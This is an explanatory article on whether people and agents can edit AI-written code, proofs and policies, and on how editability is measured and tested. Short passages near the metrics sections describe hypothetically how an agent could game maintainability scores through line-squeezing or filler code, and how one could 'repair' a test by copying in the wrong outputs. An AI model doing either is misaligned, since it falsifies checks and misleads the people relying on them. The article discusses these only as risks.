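# Whether people can still edit and maintain code, proofs and policies written by AI

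## What is editability, and how does it differ from correctness?

Editability is how easily a given person or group can make an intended change to something without breaking what should stay the same. It matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems now write programs, formal mathematical proofs, company rules and decision-making procedures that people keep using long after the AI has finished. Here, *output* means any lasting thing that an AI has produced and that people rely on.

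Correctness is separate from editability. An output is correct if it meets its *specification*, a statement of what it should do or prove. *Verification* means checking the output against that specification through tests, human review or a machine-checked proof. An output can pass all these checks even if nobody can confidently edit it.

### Code, proofs and policies

Much AI-written code now comes from *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor and a test runner. An agent searches the existing code, changes a few files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It typically submits its work to a shared codebase as a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that someone reviews before merging it. Tests do much of the checking. Each one runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output.

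Formal proofs go through a stricter check. In *Lean*, a programming language and proof assistant, a mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof, and a small core program called the *kernel* checks each step. As Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proof-Refactor*, training on this check is straightforward because a proof either compiles or does not, which gives a precise reward signal. People also review every contribution to *Mathlib*, the main Lean library, for style and generality as well as validity, but a generated proof that stays outside the library doesn't get this review.

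AI produces "policies" in two senses of the word. A *written rule* is a policy in words or formal rules, such as a regulation, a company's expenses policy or an access-control file that lists who may open what. A *decision policy* is a procedure that maps situations to actions, such as a scheduling rule or a neural network that steers a machine. People check policies in more varied ways than they check code or proofs. They read a draft regulation and ask whether it matches what they intended, administrators can try an access-control file on sample requests, and engineers run a controller in simulation before they trust it with equipment.

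### Who edits, and what they want to change

Software engineers have long called the editability of code *maintainability*. The final draft of the international standard on software maintenance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering* (2021), defines it as the effectiveness and efficiency with which someone can modify a product or system. The draft removes the phrase "by the intended maintainers", which ended an earlier ISO definition. Its notes still mention maintainers, because maintainability may mean either an inherent capability of the product or the quality that its maintainers experience. Another note includes business staff and end users among the people who make modifications.

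Thomas Green and Alan Blackwell studied notations of all kinds, from programming languages to sheet music. In *Cognitive Dimensions of Information Artefacts* (1998), they use the word *viscosity* for resistance to change. They attribute viscosity to a whole system, made up of the notation, the tools for handling it and the medium that holds it, and insist that a notation alone has none. For example, the same paragraph is easy to revise in a word processor and tedious to revise in ink.

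Correctness depends only on whether an output O satisfies its specification S. Editability depends on how much work and risk it takes for a particular editor, with particular tools and knowledge, to turn O into a new output O′ that satisfies a new specification S′. The work includes finding the right places, making the change and repairing whatever the change disturbs. The risk is that the change causes damage nobody notices. Editability therefore varies with the editor and the intended edit, even when O stays the same.

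Edits to AI outputs fall into three cases, depending on who makes the change. *Direct editing* means that a person makes the change without AI help. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) hold in *Echoes of AI* that human developers must keep this ability for the foreseeable future, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

*Editing through AI* means that a person states the change and an AI carries it out. In the extreme case, the person works only on the specification. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent. Claude Code, an existing agent, built a new agent from the specification, and the new agent then built another from the same specification. Under this approach, someone who wants a different agent would revise the specification and have an AI write the program again.

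A working system may also be impossible to edit in practice. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) called a program dead once the team that understood it had dissolved. He noted that a dead program may keep running and producing useful results, so the problem becomes apparent only when someone asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. A neural network controller can be close to this condition from the start. An engineer can change any of the numbers that make up the network, but seldom knows which ones to change for a given change in behaviour, and so trains a replacement.

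People return to a finished output because it has a fault, its environment has changed or they want something different from it. The ISO/IEC/IEEE maintenance categories roughly match these reasons. Corrective maintenance fixes a discovered problem. Adaptive maintenance keeps software usable when its environment changes, such as when a new operating system arrives. Perfective and additive maintenance improve the software or add new functions. The same reasons apply outside software. A formal proof may need work because Mathlib, which it depends on, has changed or because someone wants a more general theorem, and an expenses policy may need work because an employee has found a loophole.

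### Why verification cannot settle the matter

Verification compares an output with a fixed specification, but most reasons for editing change the specification. The maintenance standard distinguishes corrections, which bring software back to existing requirements, from enhancements, which implement new ones. The old specification can show whether an edit succeeded only when the edit is a correction. Even then, the existing tests may not show this, since they missed the bug in the first place.

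In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew 300 real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects, including 90 bug fixes and 150 changes that added features or altered behaviour. Each change needed at least one test that failed on the old code and passed on the new. The researchers wrote such a test for the 108 changes whose developers had not supplied one. The sample leans towards visible changes because it excludes pure reorganisation and routine dependency updates. Still, for these changes, passing all the old tests would not have shown whether anyone had made the requested edit.

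A small example shows how far the two properties can come apart. A shop delivers to three zones and sorts parcels into four weight bands, and its specification is a list of twelve fees in euros:

| Zone | Up to 1 kg | 1–5 kg | 5–10 kg | 10–20 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 4 | 6 | 9 | 13 |
| Regional | 6 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Remote | 9 | 11 | 14 | 18 |

Program A stores the twelve fees directly. Program B stores four band prices (4, 6, 9 and 13) and three zone surcharges (0, 2 and 5), and calculates each fee by adding a band price and a zone surcharge. Both programs pass a test that checks all twelve fees. Because there are no other cases, both are fully correct.

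Then the courier for the remote zone raises its price by one euro. Updating B takes one edit, changing a 5 to a 6. Updating A takes four, changing 9, 11, 14 and 18 to 10, 12, 15 and 19. If ten parts of the shop's software (the checkout, the invoices, the returns page and so on) each have their own copy of A's table, the same price change takes forty edits. A test that calls only the checkout's copy won't detect invoices left at the old price.

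Some changes are easier to make in A. Suppose the shop wants to charge 16 euros for the heaviest remote parcels and leave the other eleven fees alone. That takes one edit in A, but in B somebody has to add an exception to the formula, because no adjustment of band prices and surcharges would change only that fee. Green and Blackwell note that viscosity can differ so much between operations that an overall figure means little. Ease of editing also depends on the editor. An agent might make all forty edits in a minute, while a shop manager whose settings page shows only prices and surcharges could change B but not A.

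AI systems do write programs like A. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 combinations of model and setup a small C++ project with an addition function, and asked in three steps for support for more types of number. Seventeen of the 23 wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. A single generic definition would have covered them all, including types not yet requested. Both designs passed every unit test.

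Across the benchmark's 21 such tasks, 64 of 483 results (13.3%) passed all the functional tests but failed a hidden check on structure. The hidden checks encode what Zhu and colleagues regard as good design, and nobody timed a person making the next change. Four one-line copies would not trouble many programmers. The result shows that functional tests miss such differences in structure, but not how much the differences hinder later changes. Evidence on that is mixed, and one controlled trial by Borg and colleagues found no significant difference when new developers extended code that others had written with AI assistants.

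### What makes a correct output hard to change

Duplication makes program A harder to edit. Green and Blackwell call this effect *repetition viscosity*, meaning that one intended change requires many separate actions, such as changing American spellings to British ones by hand throughout a long document. The classic remedy is a new abstraction, a single named thing that stands for all the copies. Turning A into B applies this remedy. It is also an example of *refactoring*, which means reorganising code or a proof without changing what it does or proves.

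A dependence is hidden when one part of an output relies on another but the editor can't see this from the place where they are working. In a spreadsheet, a formula shows which cells it uses, but a cell doesn't show which formulas use it, so changing a figure in someone else's spreadsheet is risky. Green and Blackwell say the work of uncovering such a link depends on the length of the trail, the number of branches and the effort of following each step. They add that people are tempted to guess when the trails get long.

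Duplication can create hidden dependence. In one task, Zhu and colleagues ask for a new way of typing a search filter in a project that already has code for reading and validating filters. The shortcut is to write a second validator for the new form. The two validators then have to agree, but the next editor will find nothing in either one to show that the other exists.

Even visible dependence can make a small change spread, an effect that Green and Blackwell call *knock-on viscosity*. Their example is a school timetable, about as simple as a written rule gets:

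| Class | 9–10 | 10–11 | 11–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | Adams | Burke | Cooke |
| Year 2 | Cooke | Davis | Adams |
| Year 3 | Burke | Adams | Davis |

Someone wants Mr Adams to take Year 1 at ten instead of nine. At ten he already teaches Year 3, and Ms Burke teaches Year 1. She cannot take Year 1 at nine instead, because she teaches Year 3 then. The smallest repair swaps Adams and Burke in both years, which changes four of the timetable's nine cells to move one lesson. The original timetable was correct in every cell, with no teacher in two places at once, because the cells constrained each other.

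Programmers contain this spread with an *interface*, the definitions and basic functions through which other code uses a component without relying on its internal details. In a proof library, the definitions and basic results serve the same purpose. While the interface stays fixed, people can easily rebuild what is behind it. Changing the interface itself is harder because the change affects all the code that relies on it.

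Overly narrow results are a particular problem in proofs. Fu and colleagues argue that a system rewarded for compiling has no incentive to extract a useful argument from the proof where it first needs it, or to use the library's definitions instead of its own. They illustrate how they extract such arguments with a Lean theorem that also shows the problem of narrowness. The theorem says that s ∩ t equals t ∩ s for two sets of natural numbers, and its proof repeats the same three-line argument, once in each direction. The theorem covers only sets of natural numbers, although nothing in the proof depends on numbers. Anyone who needs the result for sets of points has to generalise the theorem or prove it again.

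In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) contrasted theorems of the form "every X is a Y" with theorems hedged by five conditions and three special cases. They thought the second kind, even if valid, was unlikely ever to become part of shared mathematical knowledge.

Lost reasons are harder to see in the text because they are missing from it. In the delivery table, the regional fee for 5 to 10 kg and the remote fee for 1 to 5 kg are both 11 euros, and program A doesn't show that this is a coincidence. Anyone rebuilding B from A's table has a worse problem. Band prices of 3, 5, 8 and 12 with surcharges of 1, 3 and 6 produce exactly the same twelve fees as the original figures, so both versions pass the exhaustive test. If the shop waives its surcharges for a sale, one version charges 4 euros for the lightest remote parcel and the other charges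 3, and only a person who knows what the surcharge was for can tell which is right.

These problems get worse with size, because there are more copies to find and longer trails to follow. Green and Blackwell mention an engineering workplace that formally declares a point after which nobody may substantially change a design. The staff then say the design has "congealed". Green and Blackwell also suspected that viscosity rises steeply with size in some programming languages and slowly in others, but said they knew of no data on this.

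### Naur's argument that a program is a theory

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, thought the central problem was that the reasons behind a program get lost. He held that programmers mainly produce a theory, and that the program text and its documentation are by-products. The usual view is that the text is the product.

Naur took "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person who has a theory in this sense can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them. Naur says a programmer who has the theory of a program has three abilities that go beyond any documentation. The programmer can explain how each part of the program text corresponds to something in the world, and why some of the world was left out. The programmer can also say why each part is as it is, and can respond constructively to a request for change by seeing how the new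 demand resembles what the program already does.

Naur's argument depends on that last ability. To make a good modification, someone must judge which existing facility the new demand is most like. Naur held that rules cannot capture such judgements of similarity, just as they cannot capture how people recognise faces, tunes or the taste of a wine. He concluded that documentation, which consists of statements and rules, cannot contain the theory. Newcomers acquire it as they would learn an instrument, by working alongside people who already have it.

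His main evidence is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a somewhat larger language. Group B received the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A. Group B was highly motivated, but in several major cases it ignored facilities that the documentation described at length and proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

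In Naur's account, editability differs from correctness because a given modification can usually be made "in many different ways, all correct". Some of these ways extend the theory, while others are patches added from outside, and only a person who has the theory can tell them apart. A program may therefore decay through a series of changes that each pass their tests.

The compiler story shows that one set of good documents failed one capable team, but other documents might have succeeded. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documentation alone, then warns that trying to do so is costly and may yield a theory different from the original. Only the second claim seems defensible, because new teams do learn to work on old programs, though their understanding may differ from that of the first builders. For long-dead programs, Naur preferred to discard the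 text and let the new team solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more.

Computers can now recognise faces, the skill in Naur's comparison, without rules that anyone could write down. So knowledge that resists being put into rules need not be limited to humans, as Naur assumed it was. An AI might therefore hold something like the theory of a program, but this doesn't imply that an agent holds the theory of the particular program it wrote last month.

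Recent writers on coding agents draw opposite lessons from Naur. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) rejects his view outright, arguing that a coding agent starts each session with no memory of the last. Any theory of the program must therefore be kept outside the agent, and the paper holds that most of it is kept in the code. The first claim is sound for agents without memory between sessions, but the second is weaker. The code may lack the theory an agent needs, as the two versions of the surcharge show.

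*A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) states the other implication, that if Naur is right, the model cannot learn the program's theory and the programmer alone has to build and remember it. The paper contrasts this with the view that well-written natural language can convey a program's theory very effectively. That is the hope behind literate programming, Donald Knuth's practice of writing a program as an explanation for human readers with the code embedded in it.

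AI authorship makes Naur's worry more serious because there may never have been a team that held the theory. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, applies his argument to teams that work with AI agents. She warns that they may not know how the code carries out their intentions, even when the code is easy to understand. She uses the term *cognitive debt* for this loss of shared understanding, whatever the quality of the code.

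### Do checks make editing safer?

Many working programmers would give Naur a good reply: nothing could help editability more than verification, because an editor with good checks can manage with much less of the theory. People editing something they half understand fear breaking it without noticing. Thorough tests take away much of that fear, because the editor can make a change, rerun them and learn within minutes what has gone wrong. Machine-checked proofs are safer still to edit. Someone can rewrite a Lean proof by trial and error, with only a dim idea of why the old one worked, and if the kernel accepts the result, the theorem is still proved.

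The experiment by Pan and colleagues gives the reply some support. They arranged their 300 changes into 100 sequences of three and had AI agents work through them. The agents attempted each later task twice, once on top of the human developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Their success rate was on average 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier changes.

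The disadvantage was concentrated where the agents' earlier work had already broken something. Two-thirds of the starting points that agents had made for themselves failed tests from earlier steps. When the inherited code passed all of those tests and the next task was not already done, the disadvantage disappeared. The difference was then 2.7 points in favour of the agent's own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1).

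So for an AI editor, code that still does everything it used to do seems about as good a starting point as the developers' code. Two things limit how far this supports the reply. The editors were agents working on mostly small projects (the median had 1,744 lines of Python), and a person might struggle with code that an agent reads easily. The agents also never saw the tests, so the experiment measures the harm from broken behaviour, and only indirectly the protection an editor gets from running tests after each change.

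The reply is strongest when behaviour should stay the same, as in refactoring. Fu and colleagues define the refactoring of a proof so that the new proof may use new helper results but must still prove exactly the same formal statement S, which the kernel checks. Likewise, when someone turns program A into program B, no fee should change, and the twelve-case test catches any that does. Tests for ordinary programs can miss errors, because they cover only the cases that someone thought of.

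It fails where the tests or the theorem must change too. When the remote surcharge goes up by a euro, eight of the twelve expected fees remain valid and can still catch mistakes in the local and regional prices, but the four expected remote fees are now wrong. If an editor of program A updates three of the remote fees and forgets the fourth, the old test fails on the three correct fees and passes on the wrong one. If an agent then repairs the test by copying in whatever the program returns, all twelve cases pass and the test now specifies the wrong fee.

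Pan and colleagues ran into a mild form of this when they built their benchmark. In a handful of sequences, the developers later chose to redefine behaviour that an earlier test checked, so the researchers had to retire the outdated tests for those sequences to make sense.

The difference between correctness and editability is clearer for proofs. A proof of S does not prove a changed statement S′. If the theorem has to change, the kernel can reject the old proof and locate the steps that no longer work, but it cannot supply new ones. In 1979, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis listed "the inevitability of change" among their reasons for doubting that formal verification of programs would ever be worthwhile. Their central argument was that nobody would come to believe proofs too long and dull for people to read and discuss. Machine checking has greatly weakened that argument, but the point about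 change still holds because it does not depend on whether people read the proofs.

After almost any edit that changes what an output should do, some checks fail. A few fail because the edit broke something, and others fail only because they test for the old requirements. Running the test suite cannot distinguish the two, because the checks themselves may be out of date. That takes a person, or an AI that people have reason to trust, who knows what each check was meant to protect. This knowledge is a fair part of what Naur meant by having the theory of a program.

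## How can editability be measured?

The most direct way to measure editability is to give someone a change to make and record what happens. These trials are slow and expensive, so researchers and companies mostly calculate scores from the text of the code, study what happened to the code after release, or ask experienced programmers for their opinion instead.

### Scores calculated from the code

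A static metric is a number that a tool calculates from a program's text without running the program. One of the oldest is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976 to count the independent paths through a function. A tool draws the function as a graph. Each node is a block of code, and each edge is a possible step from one block to the next. The formula is

complexity = E − N + 2P

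where E is the number of edges, N is the number of nodes and P is the number of separate graphs (1 for a single function). Take a 12-line function with three if-statements in a row. Its graph has seven nodes (three conditions, the three blocks they guard and the end) and nine edges, so its complexity is 9 − 7 + 2 = 4. With simple branches like these, counting the branches and adding one gives the same answer. The metric is still in use. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (2026) sorts functions by complexity and nesting depth to test how well language models understand them.

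Halstead volume, from 1977, measures how much text a reader has to take in. It is calculated from the code's length and vocabulary. The length is the total number of operators (such as a plus sign) and operands (such as a variable), counting repeats. The vocabulary is the number of different operators and operands.

volume = length × log₂(vocabulary)

If the function has length 40 and vocabulary 16, its volume is 40 × 4 = 160.

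The maintainability index dates from 1992 and combines both metrics with the number of lines. Kapitsaki, Lavazza and colleagues, in *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability*, use the classic version, where V is the volume, G is the cyclomatic complexity and LOC is the number of lines of code:

index = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln LOC

For the example, this gives 171 − 26.4 − 0.9 − 40.3, or about 103. A higher index is supposed to mean easier maintenance, but the index depends heavily on length. With everything else fixed, adding a thirteenth line lowers it by 1.3 points, more than five extra branches would.

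All three scores miss things that matter to an editor. None of them would change if someone replaced every variable name with a meaningless one. They also miss duplication between files. In the delivery-fee example, each of the ten copies of the fee table would score the same as a single copy.

The tool company SonarSource introduced *cognitive complexity* in 2017 to account for nesting, which cyclomatic complexity ignores. The score adds more for a branch inside another branch. Three if-statements in a row score 3 and three nested ones score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while cyclomatic complexity is 4 in both cases.

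### Do the scores predict how well people understand code?

Most studies that check these metrics against people test reading, not editing. Their results are still informative, because an editor usually has to understand code before changing it.

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, showed 50 Java methods to 63 people, mostly students. Each reader studied a method and said whether they understood it. Readers who said yes then answered three questions about the method with it hidden. The researchers compared the 444 results with 121 metrics, including some that described the documentation and the reader's experience. Of the 73 metrics left after they dropped near-duplicates, 51 had no correlation with any measure of understanding. The strongest correlation was about 0.16, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect.

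*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) reports a better result for cognitive complexity, from a meta-analysis of ten studies with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. The score correlated at 0.54 with the time people spent on the code and at −0.29 with their ratings of how understandable it was. The correlation with correct answers was only −0.13, and individual studies ranged from −0.52 to 0.57. The researchers suggest that readers make up for harder code by spending longer on it.

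The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged over all the readers of each piece of code before calculating correlations, which removes much of the variation between people. Scalabrino and colleagues used individual results, and found that these varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. A metric may therefore give some indication of which code takes longer on average, but very little of how a particular maintainer will cope.

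Kapitsaki and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study of bug fixing. In the original experiment, three master's students with similar skills repaired faulty Java methods, and models based on code metrics predicted their times with typical errors of 27–32%. In the replication, seven undergraduates with more varied skills worked on the same methods, and the metrics no longer correlated with repair times. When several of them fixed the same method, the slowest often took nearly twice as long as the fastest. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the same researchers also found hardly any correlation when they reanalysed Scalabrino's larger dataset.

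Newer work has mostly confirmed that scores for isolated pieces of code are weak measures. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes the relationship between complexity metrics and human behaviour as weak at best. Comparisons between two pieces of code look more promising. In *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025) trained ten types of model, including two language models, on 150 Java snippets. The models rarely beat simple guessing rules when predicting a single snippet's level of comprehensibility, but did so in 96.8% of configurations when predicting which of two snippets readers would, on average, find easier. This is encouraging for anyone choosing between two versions of an AI's output, although the models learned from how people read code, not how they edited it.

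Another approach is to measure the reader as well as the code. *GazePrinter* (2026) points out that a complexity score stays the same even when a programmer returns to familiar code and finds it easier. *NRevisit* (2025) instead counts how often a reader's eyes return to each region of the code. These counts correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with mental effort estimated from brain activity. The method captures differences between people, but somebody has to read the code first, and the effort measured doesn't show whether they can edit it successfully.

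### Later history and expert review

Once code is in use, its version history records every change. Researchers measure *churn* (how much code later changes add, delete or modify), *survival* (how long a line stays unmodified) and *reverts* (changes that undo earlier ones). Version histories cover real changes to real projects over long periods, and often contain far more data than any trial could collect.

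But these numbers are hard to interpret as measures of editability. A line may survive for years because it is right or because people are afraid to change it. In the delivery example, the surcharge line in program B would have high churn because it is the convenient place to make the change each time the courier raises its prices. Histories also omit changes that people gave up on or never attempted. The counts themselves depend on definitions, such as whether renaming a variable modifies a line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) shows that such choices can determine whether agents' code seems to last longer than people's.

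Researchers have often treated these counts as if they measured effort. Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, reviewed 13 studies of "code smells", patterns that programmers take as signs of bad design. Only two recorded how long the work took. Three others used the number or size of changes as a substitute for effort, without citing evidence that it was a good one.

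Expert reviewers can notice things that formulas and histories miss, such as a misleading name or a design that won't accommodate a change planned for next year. But people misjudge their own understanding. De Silva and colleagues tabulate 440 of the readings from Scalabrino's experiment. In 304 of them, readers said they had understood the method, but in 89 of those 304 they answered at most one of the three questions correctly. Experienced reviewers may do better than the students who made up most of that sample, but a reviewer who approves code without changing it gets little feedback on whether they understood it.

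Researchers also use expert opinion to validate the metrics. Borg and colleagues support their use of CodeHealth, a commercial score based on code smells, partly by citing its agreement with expert assessments. If the experts overlook a problem, a metric that matches their assessments will probably miss it too.

### What a good direct trial looks like

Sjøberg and colleagues ran an unusually realistic trial using four web systems that different companies had built in Java from the same requirements. The systems ranged from about 5,000 to about 27,000 lines. The researchers hired six professional developers, who each made three assigned changes to one system and then repeated them on a second. A plug-in recorded how long they spent on each file.

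None of the 12 code smells predicted extra time once the researchers adjusted for file size and the number of revisions. Those two factors accounted for almost all the variation their model explained. But adjusting for revisions may hide some harm, because if a smell makes people revise a file more often before they get it right, the adjustment removes part of the smell's effect.

A trial of AI-written code can use the same basic design, comparing a version written by an AI with one written by people. Both versions should do the same thing at the start, or the trial will partly measure existing bugs, as Pan and colleagues' experiment did. The researchers should randomly assign the versions to editors who wrote neither.

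The researchers should also choose the changes before they see the code, and include several kinds, because a trial that only raised the remote surcharge would favour program B, while one that only changed a single fee would favour program A. They should record how long each change takes, whether it works and whether it breaks anything else. They also need to count the people who give up, because if the slowest editors abandon the hardest version, the average time of those who finish will make it look easier than it is.

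To cover both direct editing and editing through AI, the trial needs one group that may use AI and another that may not. If the AI-written version slowed down only the group without AI, people could still get their changes made, but they would depend on AI to make them. Existing trials have not made this comparison. Borg and colleagues barred AI for everyone who edited the inherited code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used only agents as editors in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, and found that static metrics of the inherited code did not explain the agents' later failures.

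The same design would work for proofs and policies. Editors could generalise a theorem or close a loophole in an expenses policy. For the theorem, the new faults would include any later proofs that stop compiling.

### How many people a trial needs

Direct trials are rare partly because programmers differ so much in speed. Completion times have a long tail of slow results, so researchers usually analyse their logarithms. If the natural log of completion time has a standard deviation σ of 0.5 and the typical time is 100 minutes, about two-thirds of people will finish in 61 to 165 minutes. A 20% slowdown adds only δ = ln 1.2 ≈ 0.182 to the log, which is small compared with σ.

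For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power), the number of people in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

This comes to 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0332, or about 120 people per arm and 240 in total. Detecting a 50% slowdown would require only about 24 per arm. The number also depends on how much completion times vary. Bug-fixing times in Kapitsaki and colleagues' study had a mean of 28.1 minutes and a standard deviation of 11.8. That corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 0.4, which would reduce the requirement to 76 per arm. Times on longer and more open tasks could easily vary more, and a log standard deviation of 0.8 would raise the requirement to about 300 per arm.

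The trial must be much larger if it also compares editors with and without AI. With σ at 0.5 again, testing for a 20% slowdown separately in each group takes about 480 people. Showing that the slowdown is 20% greater in one group than in the other takes about 950, because the test compares two slowdowns, each with its own uncertainty. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 editors to detect a medium-sized effect, and 75 completed the task. A null result from a trial of that size would not rule out a slowdown large enough to matter over years of maintenance.

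Having each person edit both versions greatly reduces the number of people needed, because it cancels out much of the difference in personal speed. If a person's log times on the two versions have a correlation of 0.5, about 60 people are enough instead of the original 240. However, people make a change faster the second time, so half the editors should start with each version, and each editor should preferably make different changes of similar difficulty on the two versions. Using agents as editors costs even less, but the result then applies to agents rather than people.

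### What happens when agents are rewarded for a metric

A metric that correlates modestly with editability can be useful as long as nobody is optimizing for it. When people write confusing code, it often has many branches, so a high branch count is a reasonable warning. But an agent rewarded for a low count can lower it without making the code any clearer, and training will favour whichever way of lowering it is easiest to find. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

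For example, an agent can raise the maintainability index of the 12-line function from 103 to about 115 just by squeezing the same code onto six lines. If it moves each of the three branches into its own function, the highest complexity of any function falls from 4 to 2 and the average falls to 1.75, but the total rises to 7 and a reader has to look at four functions instead of one. Splitting a function often helps when the pieces make sense separately, but the highest and average complexity fall even when they don't.

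An agent could also raise an average score without making the existing code any easier to edit. CodeHealth gives a file with no detected smells 10 points, and a project's score is the average over its files, weighted by length. If an agent added 1,000 lines of unnecessary code with no detected smells to a 1,000-line project that scored 8, the score would rise to 9. Something similar happened in the first phase of Borg and colleagues' experiment. One participant, who pushed an AI assistant as far as possible, added 10,788 lines, of which about 90% were comments, tests and a large library. That participant's project had the second-highest CodeHealth score of the phase. Nobody had been offered a reward for the score, and the researchers saw no sign that anyone was trying to game it.

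Agent developers could instead reward an agent when a second agent succeeds in making later changes that the first did not know about. Tricks with line breaks would not increase this reward. But it would favor code that suits agents, including code that only agents can navigate, so developers would still need people to attempt some of the changes by hand.

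## Is AI-written code harder to change in controlled experiments?

So far, the answer depends on who makes the change. People took about as long to edit code that others had written with AI help as code written without it. Agents failed somewhat more often when they edited code that an agent had written. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments also differ in many other ways.

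### People editing code written with AI help

Borg and colleagues collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025 and published their journal article in 2026. The 151 participants, about 95% of them professional developers, worked on RecipeFinder, a Java web application of about 2,000 lines. Consultants had built it for the experiment with deliberately mediocre code, incomplete tests and one planted bug.

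In the writing phase, participants added a filter that finds recipes by total preparation time. They produced 39 working solutions with AI assistants and 37 without. In the editing phase, 75 new participants, who were not allowed to use AI, each received one of those solutions at random and added a filter for cost per serving. Forty received code written with an assistant, and 35 received code written without one.

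Writers with AI finished sooner. Their median time was 30.7% shorter, and a statistical model put the saving for habitual AI users at 56% or 60% (the article gives both figures). These savings are only suggestive, because the researchers gave AI to people who already liked working with it. In the editing phase they assigned the code at random, which makes that comparison much stronger:

| Measure | Code written with AI | Code written without AI | Difference (95% interval) | Effect size |
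|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median editing time | 136 min | 173 min | −37 min (−90 to +38) | δ = −0.08 |
| Mean CodeHealth after editing (1–10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | +0.05 (−0.03 to +0.12) | d = 0.28 |
| Median test coverage after editing | 70% | 70% | 0 points (−1 to +1) | δ = 0.09 |
| Mean self-rated productivity (1–5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | −0.10 (−0.40 to +0.10) | d = −0.21 |

Cliff's δ compares every person in one group with every person in the other. A value of −0.08 means the person editing the AI-assisted code was faster in about 54% of pairs. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. None of the four differences was statistically significant (p-values from 0.24 to 0.56).

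The interval for editing time is wide. At one end, AI-assisted code cuts the typical time from 173 minutes to 83, and at the other it adds more than a fifth. A trial of this size had only a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (d = 0.5) and a 17% chance of detecting a small one (d = 0.2). The result is decent evidence against a large penalty for human editors, but the trial could easily have missed a modest penalty or benefit.

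Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about the likely effect and updates it with the data. They estimated that editing code written by a habitual AI user took 12.6% less time, with a 95% range from 45% less to 33% more. The probability of any speed-up was 76%, but it fell to 38–39% when the analysis started from a pessimistic assumption, so the data don't settle whether editing was faster. The estimate for CodeHealth was steadier, at +0.10 points for habitual users' code. The original writer's skill in Java made a slightly larger difference, at +0.16.

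### What the trial could have missed

The comparison is noisy, partly because much of the measured time probably had little to do with the inherited code. The median editor added 57 lines in one group and 80 in the other, and one participant estimated that the code changes took less than five minutes. Many participants wrote about unfamiliar Java tools or trouble setting up their computers. Across both phases, 73 of the 151 participants did not finish in one sitting, and for most of them the researchers had to use the participants' own estimates of how long they had worked, which adds more noise.

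The code also came from people who steered their AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor. The researchers saw nobody hand the whole task to an autonomous agent, though one Cursor user "felt more like a product manager than a programmer". Two participants used AI only to find their way around the codebase and wrote all the new code by hand, so the AI group's solutions included some code that no AI had written. The trial was therefore poorly suited to detecting any distinctive features of code that an agent writes unsupervised.

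The editing times also leave out people who gave up. The researchers assigned 225 people to the editing phase, and 75 submitted a working solution. Many of the others may never have looked at the code, since most of those who dropped out of the writing phase had not started. But if some quit because the code was hard to change, the editing times don't reflect that difficulty.

The edited code did differ in structure between the two groups. Among editors of AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complex method worse, compared with 31% in the other group. They usually did this by adding the cost filter to a search method that already handled the search text and the time filter. They also introduced long compound conditions more often (18% against 3%), typically by adding a third check to an existing pair. Editors of the other code more often passed loose numbers and strings between methods (26%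 against 8%). None of these differences measurably slowed anyone down. They might have slowed the addition of a fourth or fifth filter, but the trial stopped after one edit.

The lead author works for CodeScene, which sells the CodeHealth metric, and three others are consultants at a firm that offers AI-accelerated development. The team registered its plan in advance, which made it harder to pick a favorable analysis afterwards.

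### Agents editing code that an agent wrote

Patel and colleagues removed the human steering. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary coding benchmark into a two-step experiment:

1. They start with a real project, a written issue (a bug report or a request for a change) and two sets of tests. One set checks behaviour that should stay the same, and the other fails until someone resolves the issue.
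2. They delete the bodies of the relevant functions but keep the functions' names and inputs. A language model then writes a description of what the missing code did.
3. An agent fills in the missing bodies from that description. The researchers keep its version only if it passes all the tests of existing behaviour and still fails all the tests for the issue.
4. An agent then tries to resolve the original issue twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once starting from the agent's code.

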